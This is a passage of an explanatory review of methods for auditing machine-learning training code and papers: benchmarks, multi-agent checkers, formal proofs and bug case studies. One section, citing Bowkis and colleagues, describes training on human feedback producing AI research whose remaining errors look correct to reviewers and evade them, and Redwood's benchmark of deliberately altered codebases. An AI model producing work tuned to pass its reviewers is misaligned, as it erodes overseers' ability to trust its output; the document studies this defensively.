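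Another way to test code by running it is to train the same model with separately written software. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) did this in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. They checked a group of papers on mathematical reasoning which had reported that blending supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning works better than doing one after the other. Several of these papers compared their methods with a fine-tuned model that had been trained incorrectly. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can keep the optimiser in the computer's main memory to save space on the graphics processors. In that mode, it passed on only the gradient from the first micro-batch, because the instruction that copied the gradient had been in the wrong branch of an if-statement since September 2024. Another library used in the training also took a mean of means.

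Limozin and colleagues got higher scores when they trained the same model with veRL, which does not use DeepSpeed. The gap closed once they fixed both errors. With the corrected baseline, the older two-stage method beat the new ones on mathematics. The researchers recommend that results be "cross-validated across independently implemented frameworks". Someone reading the code could have spotted the misplaced instruction, but only by opening a library that most researchers import without reading.

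Other researchers would rather prove that code is correct than test it. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, set out the method for machine learning. The developer writes the program in Lean, along with a theorem stating what the program should compute, and then tries to prove the theorem. One of their examples is a program for the derivative of log(1 + eˣ), which a programmer has wrongly written as 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the theorem to the claim that, for every x,

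1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This is false, so the proof fails, and the right-hand side shows what the program should have returned. A test at x = 0 would have missed the error because both sides equal 1/2 there. Selsam and colleagues used the method to build a small training system and proved that its sampled gradients are unbiased, unlike those of k3 when it is used in the loss.

Proofs used to be too laborious for most software, but AI may change that. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) writes that he would "much rather have the AI prove to me" that its code is correct than have people review it. A model's mistakes while looking for a proof do not matter, because the proof checker rejects them. De Moura adds that testing can give confidence, but only a proof gives a guarantee.

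Supporters of running code and supporters of proof also disagree with each other. Jiang and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove all errors before a run. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue that bugs in splitting a model across processors are "challenging to expose through testing". Their system, TrainVerify, proves that the split version computes the same thing as the model's logical specification. Both can be right, because a proof about the plan for a computation does not rule out a faulty processor. Selsam and colleagues' proof also did not cover the ordinary library that their system used for matrix operations.

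### The errors that survive matter most

An auditor that finds a high share of errors on average may still be weak at finding one kind. In a UK AI Security Institute paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the errors in AI-generated research will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are "least likely to catch". Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to its judges, which removes the mistakes they can see and leaves the others. Bowkis and colleagues also expect "alien mistakes", which do not resemble human ones and so may be hard for reviewers to recognise. Models that share parameters and training data may also make the same mistakes as each other.

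An invented example shows why the average can mislead. Suppose some code contains 90 simple slips, of which an auditor finds 90%, and 10 biased estimators, of which it finds 10%. It finds 82 of the 100 errors, and half of the 18 it misses are biased estimators. A second auditor with the same abilities finds only 9 of those 18, even if chance alone decides which errors of each kind it catches. A third leaves about 7 errors, nearly all of them biased estimators. Someone who knew only the average recall of 82% and assumed that misses were independent would have expected fewer than one error to remain after three audits.

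Bowkis and colleagues write about research that supports a judgement that the next AI system is safe. They class writing code for an experiment as a task with clear criteria for success, so applying their argument to training code goes beyond what they claim. But some training code lacks such criteria, as the dispute over k3 in the loss shows, and the worry about errors that reviewers tend to miss seems just as relevant there.

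### Where the views agree

Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about emphasis. Bianchi and colleagues themselves describe their checker as "complementing, rather than replacing, human reviewers", which is close to what Baumgärtner and Gurevych recommend. A model can find most exact errors and still miss too many to work alone. Rapid progress in models also strengthens the case for proof, because Kleppmann's proposal depends on models that can write proofs cheaply.

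Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system in use at Amazon that combines elements of all four views. An AI agent decides which checks to run on a training program, but rules fixed in advance decide whether the program passes. Each check uses a reference "not produced by the code under test", which reduces the risk that the reference and the code share an error. A second agent reconstructs every finding from the raw records, and a person confirms it. Wen and colleagues are working towards full automation, which would require much stronger evidence that the checks and the agents do not miss the same things.

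### Where they part

Researchers disagree about whether an auditor needs a specification. Bianchi and colleagues gave their checker no separate statement of what each paper should contain, because a false step in a proof is false whatever the author intended. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that models given only the code detected some discrepancies, but far fewer than when they also had the paper. The models may have detected some of these using summaries stored with the code or their memory of the paper. TrainCheck infers its rules from other runs, but a proof requires a precise statement to prove.

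Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the specification. For example, code with k3 in the loss could be proved to match GRPO's formula but not J. Kleppmann concedes that once proofs are easy to produce, the hard part will be defining the specification. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. This would work well for the mean of means, where the slow program averages over all tokens at once. It would not help with k3 if the slow program used the same formula.

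Whether running code can replace reading it is also unsettled. The DeepSpeed error supports running it, because two programs that should have agreed did not. Amazon's experience is more mixed, because the checks found most of the problems but the agent noticed some just by reading the code while preparing the checks. In one case, a program loaded an open model with some of its matrices transposed (rows and columns swapped). The matrices were square, so transposing them did not change their shape. The loss started far too high but still fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training. A comparison with a reference later confirmed the error. An experiment could give two groups of auditors the same faulty programs, let only one group run them, and count the errors that only one group finds.

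The views also differ on how much existing measurements show. Bianchi and colleagues estimated recall from errors they had invented, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Baumgärtner and Gurevych used discrepancies that people had already reported and others that GPT-5 had written. They excluded bugs unrelated to the paper's description, which would probably rule out a missing call to `zero_grad()`. Optimists can fairly object that newer models have replaced the ones in both studies. But Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors that everybody has overlooked, and a collection of reported errors contains none of these, so a high score on it would not answer their concern.

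The remaining dispute is whether different auditors miss the same errors. If they do not, a developer can make up for a mediocre model by adding several others. But if two models miss the same errors more often than chance predicts, that would not prove that shared training is the cause, because some errors are hard for everyone, as in the example with biased estimators. It would be stronger evidence of shared training if the errors the two models missed overlapped more with each other than either set did with those missed by a human expert of similar skill.

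Tests can have the same weakness as readers. If the tests and the code rest on the same wrong assumptions, de Moura writes, "testing finds nothing". Similarly, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect a bug in the reference code if the training program also runs that code. People share blind spots too, as the papers that relied on the faulty DeepSpeed code show. Replacing human reviewers with models could change how much reviewers' blind spots overlap.

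## Checking code against a written description

The best-measured kind of audit compares a program with its specification, in this case the paper that describes it. The main benchmark, SciCoQA by Baumgärtner and Gurevych, contains 92 real mismatches between papers and code and 543 synthetic ones. The best models in their tests, from 2025 and early 2026, found fewer than half of the real mismatches. A system published in September 2026 found four fifths of them.

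### What counts as a mismatch

A mismatch belongs in SciCoQA only if it changes the method, the experiment or the mathematics that the paper describes. It can take three forms:

- In a difference, the code does something other than what the paper states. One program should measure a model's confidence as the share of sampled answers that are correct, but it takes the maximum instead of the mean. One correct answer in five then gives 1 instead of 0.2, and the program uses this number to build training data.
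- In a code omission, the code lacks a step that the paper describes. For example, each worker in a distributed training run should add up gradients from several batches, but the loop stops after the first.
- In a paper omission, the code contains an important step that the paper never mentions. One program squeezes two quantities into the range from 0 to 1, although nothing in the paper restricts them.

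The real cases consist of 51 differences, 12 code omissions and 29 paper omissions. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also sort them by the part of the research they affect: algorithms (25%), losses (24%), training procedures (17%), model architecture (12%), data (12%) and evaluation (10%).

The benchmark excludes ordinary bugs, settings that a user can change in a configuration file, and routine engineering such as adding a tiny number to a denominator. The models were also told not to report bugs unrelated to the paper. Excluding bugs removes many silent errors from the test. A missing minus sign would qualify if the paper prints the equation, but a mean of means would qualify only if the paper specifies how to average. A GRPO program with k3 in the loss would not qualify, because it matches its formula. A model could therefore do very well on SciCoQA and still miss errors that don't contradict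 anything in a paper.

### Where the cases came from

The real cases come from people who tried to use or repeat published work. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 10,636 user reports from 1,890 code repositories on GitHub. A small language model picked out 232 that seemed to describe a mismatch between a paper and its code, and the researchers kept 59. They also gathered 171 published attempts to reproduce a paper, from which GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates and the researchers kept 65. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each case against the paper and the code, and the researchers settled the cases where the models disagreed. That left 92 cases from 72 papers.

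This procedure makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it may also make the test easier. It would have excluded any mismatch that neither model could confirm even when told what to look for, and both models were later among the auditors.

For the synthetic cases, GPT-5 read 204 papers with their code, half from computer science and half from other fields, and proposed small code changes that would contradict the paper. The average change added two or three lines and removed three. GPT-5 was instructed to avoid changes that would look wrong from the code alone, so that finding them should require reading the paper.

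### What the models found

Each of 22 models received the paper's text and the code in a single prompt and returned a list of mismatches. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, judged whether the list contained the known mismatch, and this judging adds some error. The last column of the table gives the result when the prompt contained only the code.

| Model | Released | Recall, real | Recall, synthetic | Recall, real, without the paper |
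|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 46.7% | 56.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | August 2025 | 46.7% | 64.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | August 2025 | 42.4% | 47.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 41.3% | 70.0% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 39.1% | 48.4% | 18.5% |

GPT-5's 70.0% recall on the synthetic cases is a poor measure of its ability, because GPT-5 wrote them. Its recall is 29 points higher on these cases than on the real ones, compared with a gap of 9 or 10 points for the two Gemini models in the table. The synthetic cases are still useful for ranking models, since the two sets of scores are closely correlated across all 22 models (r = 0.94).

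Recall also depends on how many mismatches a model reports. GPT-5 Mini listed 5.3 per paper, compared with 4.6 for GPT-5. GPT-5 Codex, a version specialised for programming, listed only 2.2 and found 27.2% of the real cases. Its recall may be low partly because it detected mismatches that it did not report.

The paper and its appendices do not break recall down by category, so they do not show how well models find loss or algorithm mismatches. Baumgärtner and Gurevych released the models' answers and the category labels, so anyone could calculate this. The result would be rough, since only 22 of the real cases concern a loss and each would change recall by 4.5 percentage points. Explicit mathematics may help, but the evidence is slight because there were only ten MATLAB cases. GPT-5 found 90% of the synthetic mismatches in MATLAB code, compared with 70% in Python, and the researchers suggest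 that MATLAB's notation is closer to the equations in papers.

### How often the reports were right

To measure precision, the researchers checked by hand 224 reports on 20 language and vision papers that did not correspond to a known mismatch. Most were correct. Combined with the mismatches already on record, they made a pool of 129, or more than six per paper. The people who originally complained about these papers had evidently noticed only a fraction of the mismatches.

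Baumgärtner and Gurevych scored models against this pool twice. They based the first count on their own annotations. For the second, the judge model compared every model's reports with the pool, and a mismatch counted as found if a report matched any one description of it.

| Model | Precision, first count | Recall, first count | Precision, second count | Recall, second count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
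| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% | 84.1% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% | 85.7% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% | 68.9% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | – | – | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 76.1% | 50.4% |

These figures overstate recall for the first three models, because their reports make up most of the pool. The 129 mismatches don't include any that all three models missed and nobody had complained about. Precision for the last two models is probably too low, since a correct report counts as wrong if the mismatch isn't already in the pool.

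The stronger models' false reports rarely came from misreading the code. GPT-5 misread the code in one of ten false reports. Others arose from ambiguous wording in the paper or a wrong assumption about a library function. Gemini 2.5 Pro made three false reports, one because text recognition had dropped a term from a formula and another because the model misremembered a formula from a different paper. GPT-OSS 20B misread the code in 20 of its 34 false reports.

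### Long programs, new papers and missing papers

Recall fell as the prompt grew. When the relevant code lay within the first 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 found 77.5% of all mismatches, real and synthetic. When some of it came after 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 found 50.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall dropped from 64.4% to 37.3%. Nearly all of these prompts fit within both models' context windows, so truncation does not explain the fall. Baumgärtner and Gurevych attribute it to difficulty in reasoning over long texts. Larger projects may also contain subtler mismatches. Separating the two explanations would require placing the same mismatch at different points in the same code.

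Most models also did worst on papers from 2025, most of which were too recent to be in their training data. A model trained on a paper, its code or a discussion of either has an advantage it would not have with new research code.

Without the paper as a specification, the eight best models' average recall on the real cases fell from 39.9% to 20.8%. Even the lower figure may be too high for an auditor with no specification at all, since stored summaries or memory may have helped the models.

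On the synthetic cases, the average fell less, from 52.5% to 36.3%, and GPT-5 still found 51.0%. This is surprising because GPT-5 was supposed to make changes that could not be detected from the code alone. Some changes may not have fit the surrounding code or its comments.

### Why undocumented steps are the hardest to find

An auditor can find steps missing from the code by looking there for each step the paper describes. Models were accordingly best at finding these code omissions. On real and synthetic cases together, GPT-5 found 70.1% of code omissions, 68.0% of differences and 51.6% of paper omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 62.7%, 56.4% and 41.9%, respectively.

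The checklist doesn't help with a paper omission, so the auditor has to go through the code and check whether the paper mentions each step. Usually it doesn't, and usually that is fine, because a program has to load files, save results and avoid dividing by zero, and no paper describes all of this. The auditor must therefore judge which undocumented steps matter. In the example with the two squeezed quantities, one multiplies the signal inside a network and the other is added to it. Squeezing them means that the network can shrink the signal but never amplify it, and can shift it up but never down. An ordinary call to a sigmoid function does the squeezing, and such programs are full of similar calls.

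This also explains why results depend on who reported the mismatch. GPT-5 found 54.8% of the mismatches from GitHub but only 30.0% of those from reproduction attempts. Half of the mismatches from reproduction attempts are paper omissions, because people who rebuild a method from its description run into the steps it leaves out.

### A penalty with the wrong sign

One of the loss mismatches in SciCoQA has the formula and notation of Mallasto, Frellsen and colleagues (2019), in *(q,p)-Wasserstein GANs*. Their method trains one network to generate images and a second, the critic, to help measure how far the generated images are from real ones. The distance is the lowest total cost of turning one collection of images into the other, where c(x, y) is the cost of turning image x into image y. The critic assigns each image x a number φ(x), from which the program computes a companion function φᶜ(y).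 The method requires φ(x) + φᶜ(y) never to exceed c(x, y). The slack in this constraint is

ξ(x, y) = c(x, y) − φ(x) − φᶜ(y)

and a negative ξ means that the critic has violated it. The paper therefore adds the penalty

P₂ = λ₂ × Σ min(ξ, 0)²

where λ₂ sets its weight. The code computes

```
torch.mean(torch.clamp(full_xi_vals, min=0)**2)
```

The word "min" appears in both the formula and the code, but with opposite effects. In the formula, min(ξ, 0) keeps negative values and replaces positive ones with zero. In PyTorch, `clamp` with `min=0` sets a lower limit of zero, so it keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If ξ is −2, the formula gives a penalty of 4 and the code gives 0. If ξ is 3, the formula gives 0 and the code gives 9. Using `max=0` would have matched the formula. An auditor who only compares names will miss this error, which testing a single negative number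 would reveal.

The error's effect on training is less obvious. Mallasto and colleagues also summarise their method as a step-by-step algorithm, where the penalty is ξ² without the min and so applies to both positive and negative ξ. The paper therefore contains two different specifications, and the code matches neither.

For each y, φᶜ(y) is the smallest value of c(x, y) − φ(x) over a set of images x, so ξ cannot be negative for any x in that set. The experiments used two choices of set. One contains all the real and generated images in the batch, so no violation can occur among the images that the penalty covers. The printed formula is then always zero, and the code's penalty equals the one in the algorithm. *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (2019) calls such penalties unnecessary for this method because the way φᶜ is computed already enforces the constraint.

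If the program computes φᶜ as the paper describes, correcting the sign would disable this penalty in that setting. As written, the code pushes the slack towards zero for every pair of images, although the constraint permits positive slack. A reader who knows one PyTorch function can notice the mismatch, but deciding what to do about it requires a derivation.

### Searching in both directions

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dude* that a single model tends to read the paper first and then look for matching code, which is the wrong direction for finding what the paper omits. Their system divides the work among several agents, all running the same model, and searches in both directions.

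In the search from paper to code, one agent splits the paper into separate claims about the algorithm, loss, data and so on. If a claim refers to earlier work ("we split the data as in..."), the agent looks that work up on the web. A second agent finds the corresponding code and labels the claim as matched, partly matched, mismatched or not found. Because papers are vaguer than programs, this agent may read too much into a claim and wrongly flag code that implements it in another legitimate way. To prevent this, a negotiation stage follows, in which one agent checks whether each verdict over-interprets the claim and restates the claim more exactly from the paper, and another compares the restated claim with the code. Two rounds are usually enough.

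In the search from code to paper, one agent lists notable steps in the code that the first search did not cover, using a guide to what tends to matter in each category. A second agent discards steps that have little to do with the paper's contribution. For example, storing numbers at low precision is essential in a paper on compressing models but trivial in most others. The second agent then looks for the remaining steps in the paper, and any it does not find go into the report as paper omissions.

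Liu and colleagues tested the system and several simpler ones on the 92 real cases, using GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4, two models from the first half of 2026.

| System | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | DeepSeek V4 recall | DeepSeek V4 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 58.7% | 91.5% | 52.2% | 84.2% |
| Single agent, told to search both ways | 64.1% | 84.3% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| Several agents debating | 59.8% | 93.2% | 67.4% | 80.5% |
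| Plain multi-agent, both ways | 75.0% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 76.4% |
| Dude without the filter | 81.5% | 74.3% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Dude without negotiation | 75.0% | 87.3% | 70.7% | 90.3% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 93.2% |

With GPT-5.4, the single agent found 54 of the 92 mismatches and made 5 false reports. Splitting the search among agents that worked in both directions raised these numbers to 69 mismatches and 24 false reports. The full system found 74 mismatches and made 5 false reports. The filter accounts for most of the gain in precision and removed only one real mismatch. Negotiation improved both precision and the number of mismatches found, probably because more exact claims make real conflicts easier to see and false ones easier to dismiss. Across the four models for which Liu and colleagues compared types of mismatch, the gain over a single agent was largest for paper omissions,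 averaging 28.5 points. With GPT-5.4, the full system used only 7% more tokens than the single agent, so extra tokens alone do not explain the improvement.

The 58.7% for GPT-5.4 is not directly comparable with the 46.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the agent could open files as needed and a different model judged the answers. The precision figures are stricter than usual because they ignore correct reports missing from the answer key, but Gemini 3.1 Pro helped decide which of the remaining reports were false. The GitHub complaints and the benchmark are also public, so a recent model could have seen some answers in training, and an agent that searches the web could find them.

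A second test avoids part of this problem. Liu and colleagues ran the systems with GPT-5.4 on 20 recent conference papers that are not in SciCoQA. The full system made 45 correct reports and 3 false ones. The single agent made 29 correct and 3 false, and the plain multi-agent version made 46 correct and 21 false. These results support the gain over a single agent, but recall can't be calculated because nobody knows how many mismatches the 20 papers contain.

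The system is much better than the models in the original study, but it still missed 18 of 92 mismatches that people had already found. Liu and colleagues did not run the full comparison on the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 because of the cost. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published SciCoQA results for models released since the middle of the year, and those models might well do better.

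### Code and descriptions that AI systems wrote

SciCoQA cannot be used to measure how often an auditor raises a false alarm on correct code, because every paper in it has at least one mismatch. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for false alarms on 96 projects for which an AI system had written both the code and a report of the results. Three Claude models searched for inconsistencies, and three of the researchers checked the models' findings and inspected the projects that seemed clean. The researchers judged 28 projects inconsistent and 68 consistent.

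All the auditors ran on GPT-5.4. One was Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Another was an adapted version of an earlier tool for spotting flaws in automated research. The third, ReAgent, extracts each claim from the report and links it to the relevant code before judging. The published accuracy and recall imply these counts for the part of the audit that only reads the code:

| Auditor | Inconsistent projects flagged, of 28 | Consistent projects flagged, of 68 |
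|---|---|---|
| Adapted earlier tool | 28 | 66 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |

The earlier tool's recall of 100% is uninformative because it flagged nearly every project. Codex had a false-alarm rate of 69%, and only 19 of the 66 projects it flagged were inconsistent, a precision of 29%. The same underlying model reached a precision of 91.5% as a single agent on SciCoQA. Precision is lower in this test partly because mismatches are rarer. The scoring is also stricter, because one trivial complaint about a consistent project counts as a false alarm, whereas SciCoQA counts individual reports. But it is more lenient in that an auditor gets credit for flagging an inconsistent project even if it names the wrong problem. ReAgent did far better with the same model, but still flagged almost a quarter of the consistent projects.

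Mismatches may be more common when AI systems write the paper. *PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that checks drafts before submission. It checks each claim about the implementation against the configuration files and then the program itself, issuing a warning if a setting differs from the paper and an error if a component is missing. It made an average of 8.4 such findings per paper on ten AI-written papers, compared with between 2.4 and 4.6 in three groups of ten papers by people. One AI-written paper describes using SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to encode materials as lists of 768 numbers, but the code never loads SciBERT and uses a different model that produces lists of 384.

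That finding is easy to confirm, but nobody has published a count of how many of the other findings are correct. Lin and colleagues asked researchers to rate the assistant's findings on 30 drafts they had written, and the researchers accepted 71% as real problems. They did not rate findings from the code check, because code for unfinished papers is often incomplete. The higher number for AI-written papers could therefore reflect more real mismatches, more false alarms, or both.

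Comparing code with its written description can find mismatches that running the code does not reveal. In 33 of the 96 projects that Shen and colleagues examined, rerunning the code reproduced the reported results. Eight of those 33 still had code that did not match its description, and ReAgent caught seven of the eight by reading the code.

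## Finding errors when no correct description exists

An auditor often has no correct description to compare the code with. Many training programs have no paper or design document, and where one exists, its mathematics may be wrong. The auditor must then check the code against something else, such as the rules of mathematics, the conventions of a programming library, the rest of the program, or knowledge of what the developers want.

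Suppose a program that trains a model on its own answers contains these lines:

```
variance = scores.mean()**2 - (scores**2).mean()
answers = [a for a in answers if len(a) < 500]
```

The expression for the variance subtracts its two terms in the wrong order. A variance is never negative, but for scores of 0 and 2 the line returns 1 − 2 = −1. An auditor can find this error without knowing what the program is for. The next line discards every answer of 500 tokens or more. This is sensible if the model should learn to write summaries but a serious mistake if it should learn to write long proofs, and an auditor can't tell from the nearby lines which is intended.

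The variance line is a local error because an auditor can derive it from nearby lines. The length limit is an error only given the aim. Many cases fall in between. To spot a mean of means, an auditor has to know whether the micro-batches differ in length, which may depend on another file. Using k3 in the loss is questionable, but many programs implement that formula faithfully. An auditor can derive its gradient directly but needs to know the aim to say whether the gradient is wrong.

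### Well-known mistakes in short programs

In *Navigating Pitfalls*, Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 20 common beginner mistakes in machine learning. They had Google's Gemini write short programs for typical university assignments and kept one program for each mistake. Gemini made most of the mistakes without being asked to. They then gave each model the code without comments and asked it to list the problems.

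Three of the models were open coding models, which answered 25 times per program. The fourth was GitHub Copilot, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered five times. The open models found the mistake in 30%, 35% and 37% of their answers, and Copilot found it in 50%.

Several of the mistakes concern the test set, the part of the data that developers hold back to see how a model does on new examples. If information about the test set leaks into training, the results look better than they should.

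| Mistake | Copilot's recall | Average recall of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a model only by accuracy when one category is much more common | 100% | 90% |
| Testing a model on its training data | 100% | 80% |
| Scaling the data before splitting off the test set | 100% | 31% |
| Filling in missing values before the split | 0% | 3% |
| Selecting input variables before the split | 0% | 3% |
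| Putting data from the same patient in both sets | 0% | 2% |
| Not comparing the model with a simple baseline | 0% | 0% |

Copilot seems to have recognised particular mistakes rather than applied a principle. Scaling the data, filling in missing values and selecting variables all have to wait until after the split, because each step uses statistics that should be computed without the test set. Copilot found the mistake every time for scaling and never for the other two. But each mistake was tested in only one program, so some detail of the programs could also explain the difference.

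The program with overlapping patients had a column called `patient_id`, which should have prompted the models to check whether several rows came from the same person. Instead, they often advised the developer to drop the column from the model's inputs because it carried no useful information. That advice is reasonable in itself, but it does not fix the leak.

The three open models usually noticed that nobody had tuned the model settings in one program, but Copilot never did. All four overlooked the missing baseline.

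These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Kumar and colleagues also did not count false alarms, and none of the 20 mistakes in their study is a wrong sign or a biased gradient.

### Asking about one mistake at a time

A model that does not think of a mistake by itself may still recognise it when asked. Samsonau (2026) describes a tool that uses this approach in *scicode-lint*. Claude Opus 4.6 drafts a question about each of 66 mistakes from the documentation of programming libraries, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the questions. Each question explains the mistake, describes what to look for and lists similar code that is acceptable. The question about scaling, for example, lists code that loads its statistics from a configuration file as acceptable. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then answers all 66 questions about a user's file. It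 runs on a single graphics processor, so the code does not have to leave the user's machine.

Each question comes with at least three short test programs that contain the mistake and at least three that do not. On these the small model gave the right answer 97.7% of the time. The results on other code were much less impressive:

| Code | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 generated programs with 148 intended mistakes | 58% | 85% |
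| Public notebooks with human labels, leaks during data preparation only | 65% | 100% |
| Code from 38 published papers, which Samsonau used to improve the questions | 62% | unknown |
| Code from 35 other papers | 54% | unknown |

Samsonau attributes the gap to differences between curated test programs and real code, which uses abstractions and library features that the test programs lack. The tool's history supports this explanation. When it first ran on the 38 papers, it made 408 false reports and 116 correct ones. Two rounds of revising the questions improved precision, cutting false reports to 45, but also reduced correct reports by about a quarter, to 85.

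The figures also measure different things. Roughly half of the test programs contain the mistake in question, whereas a real file contains few of the 66 mistakes. The last row of the table covers 45 files, or 45 × 66 = 2,970 answers. Of these, 74 reported a mistake, and 34 of those reports were false. This false-alarm rate of about 1% is no worse than the 97.7% would suggest, but false reports made up nearly half of the total because genuine mistakes were about equally rare.

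Precision was especially low for the mistakes closest to training mathematics. In the 38 papers, only 5 of 21 reports in the most serious class, which includes leaks and missing calls to `zero_grad()`, were correct. In the other 35 papers, reports about model training had a precision of 11%, although this figure must be based on few reports. One likely reason for the low precision is that the tool reads a single file, while the call that clears the gradient may be in another.

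A larger model would probably answer the questions better. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the questions and then judged most of the reports, so it may have shared some of the misconceptions in the questions. A fixed list also covers only mistakes that somebody has thought of. It could include k3 in the loss, but not a new estimator that a developer derived incorrectly.

### Formal errors and design choices

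Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a 2026 benchmark from nine deliberately altered research codebases. The best auditor had an AUROC of 0.77, meaning it had a 77% chance of rating an altered codebase as more suspicious than an unaltered one, where guessing would give 50%. Auditors were far better at locating formal errors in code or mathematics than poor design choices. A formal error breaks a rule of mathematics or programming whatever the developers want, while a poor design choice is legitimate code that does not serve their aim.

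The pattern is similar for honest mistakes. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. The students fitted models to data that change over time, such as the number of people with a disease. About five other students reviewed each project, and the instructor combined their comments with his own. The AI reviews came from four agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, that could read the report and both read and run the code.

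The agent without special instructions reported errors that the human reviewers had missed, in code that ran normally but computed the wrong quantity. In one disease model, the program compared a count of recoveries with data on new infections. In another project, the algorithm that measures how well a model fits the data had run on simulated data instead of the real data, so the published fit was meaningless. Neither error is visible in a single line, so the agent had to follow a variable through the program and notice that two parts of the program were inconsistent.

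The human reviewers raised 271 issues that all four agents missed, few of which broke a formal rule. Seventy-nine concerned whether the argument was coherent, 77 what a statistical result meant, and 40 how to change a model that did not fit. Another 15 required knowledge of the subject, such as whether a set of share prices accounted for stock splits. Most of the rest were about presentation.

The study shows which kinds of error each side found, but not how often. The plain agent made six or seven major criticisms per project that no human had raised, and Lee and colleagues verified only selected cases. An agent that makes many criticisms will find some real errors even if its precision is poor.

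Omissions may be easier to find when a model is given a description of what a complete program contains. Lee and colleagues gave another agent a checklist of what a sound analysis should include, along with notes from the course. In one semester's 16 projects, this agent criticised about 13 for not comparing the model with a simpler one, while the plain agent criticised none for this. All four models in the study by Kumar and colleagues missed the same omission. However, agents with a checklist focused less on errors in the code, and overall they raised hardly any more of the human reviewers' concerns than the plain agent did.

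Models may also find formal errors simply because they open the files. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collects comments from expert scientists on AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One expert said that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to find a fault that, if real, undermined the paper's core data. Another was impressed by an AI reviewer that had found inconsistent formulas in the code. But some experts admitted that they had not checked the code, so their praise is weak evidence that the reports were correct.

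TRL, a widely used library for reinforcement learning on language models, had a wrong gradient that reading the code did not reveal. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the training loss fell and the model appeared to improve even though the gradient was wrong throughout the affected runs. A contributor discovered the error only by comparing the library with the specification of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. Nobody has reported whether a language model could have found it from the code alone.

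### When the mathematics on the page is wrong

If the paper's own formula is wrong, the auditor has to check the mathematics itself. Bianchi and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5 that does this for published AI papers. One copy of the model lists possible mistakes. A second copy removes apparent false alarms and marks the mistakes that could affect the paper's results. A further step proposes a correction or states that no immediate fix is possible. Checking a paper this way costs less than 50 cents.

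To measure precision, the researchers checked all 316 reports on 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. They chose papers in which the checker had flagged at least one serious mistake, so precision could differ for papers in general. To measure recall, they put 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers and ran the checker three times on each copy. It found 60.0% of the mistakes on average and 66.7% of those in formulas and proofs. Some mistakes were simple, such as a typo in a formula, while others required advanced mathematics.

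Many of the mistakes it found in published work were local. One paper stated that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. A matrix M has this property if xᵀMx is never negative, whatever the vector x. A small example shows that the statement is false:

A = [1 0; 0 0], B = [1 1; 1 1], x = (1, −2)

For any x, xᵀAx = x₁² and xᵀBx = (x₁ + x₂)². Neither is ever negative, so both matrices have the property. But xᵀABx = x₁(x₁ + x₂), which is −1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, so the product AB does not have it. An auditor can find this error using only the sentence in the paper and some linear algebra.

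Another mistake is closer to the estimators in training code. The paper needed an average over actions that a fixed rule chooses, but its data came from actions drawn uniformly at random from a continuous range. It therefore weighted each action by the ratio of its probability under the rule to its probability under the random draw, and assumed that this ratio was bounded. But the rule puts all its probability on a single action, which the random draw has zero probability of picking, so no finite weight works. The researcher who reviewed the mistake says it invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of weighting to learn from answers that an older version of the model wrote.

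The checker was less good at judging how serious a mistake was. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, it marked 76 as potentially serious and the researchers marked 86, but only 62 were on both lists. The researchers considered the false statement about matrices serious, along with the derivation that swapped a logarithm and an integral, but the checker called both minor. Judging how serious a mistake is requires knowing what the rest of the paper depends on, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with each other about this.

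The checker proposed 207 fixes for 240 confirmed mistakes. Of these fixes, 157 (75.8%) were correct, so it correctly repaired 65% of the mistakes. In one proof, it replaced the equation G(a + b) = G(a) + G(b) with the inequality G(a + b) ≤ G(a) + G(b), which the definition of a norm guarantees, and the proof then worked.

Some of the checker's false alarms could also occur with code. For example, one paper clearly defined Z as a list of probabilities, but the checker reported that it was not one, probably because other papers use z for the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Unusual variable names in a program could mislead an auditor in the same way.

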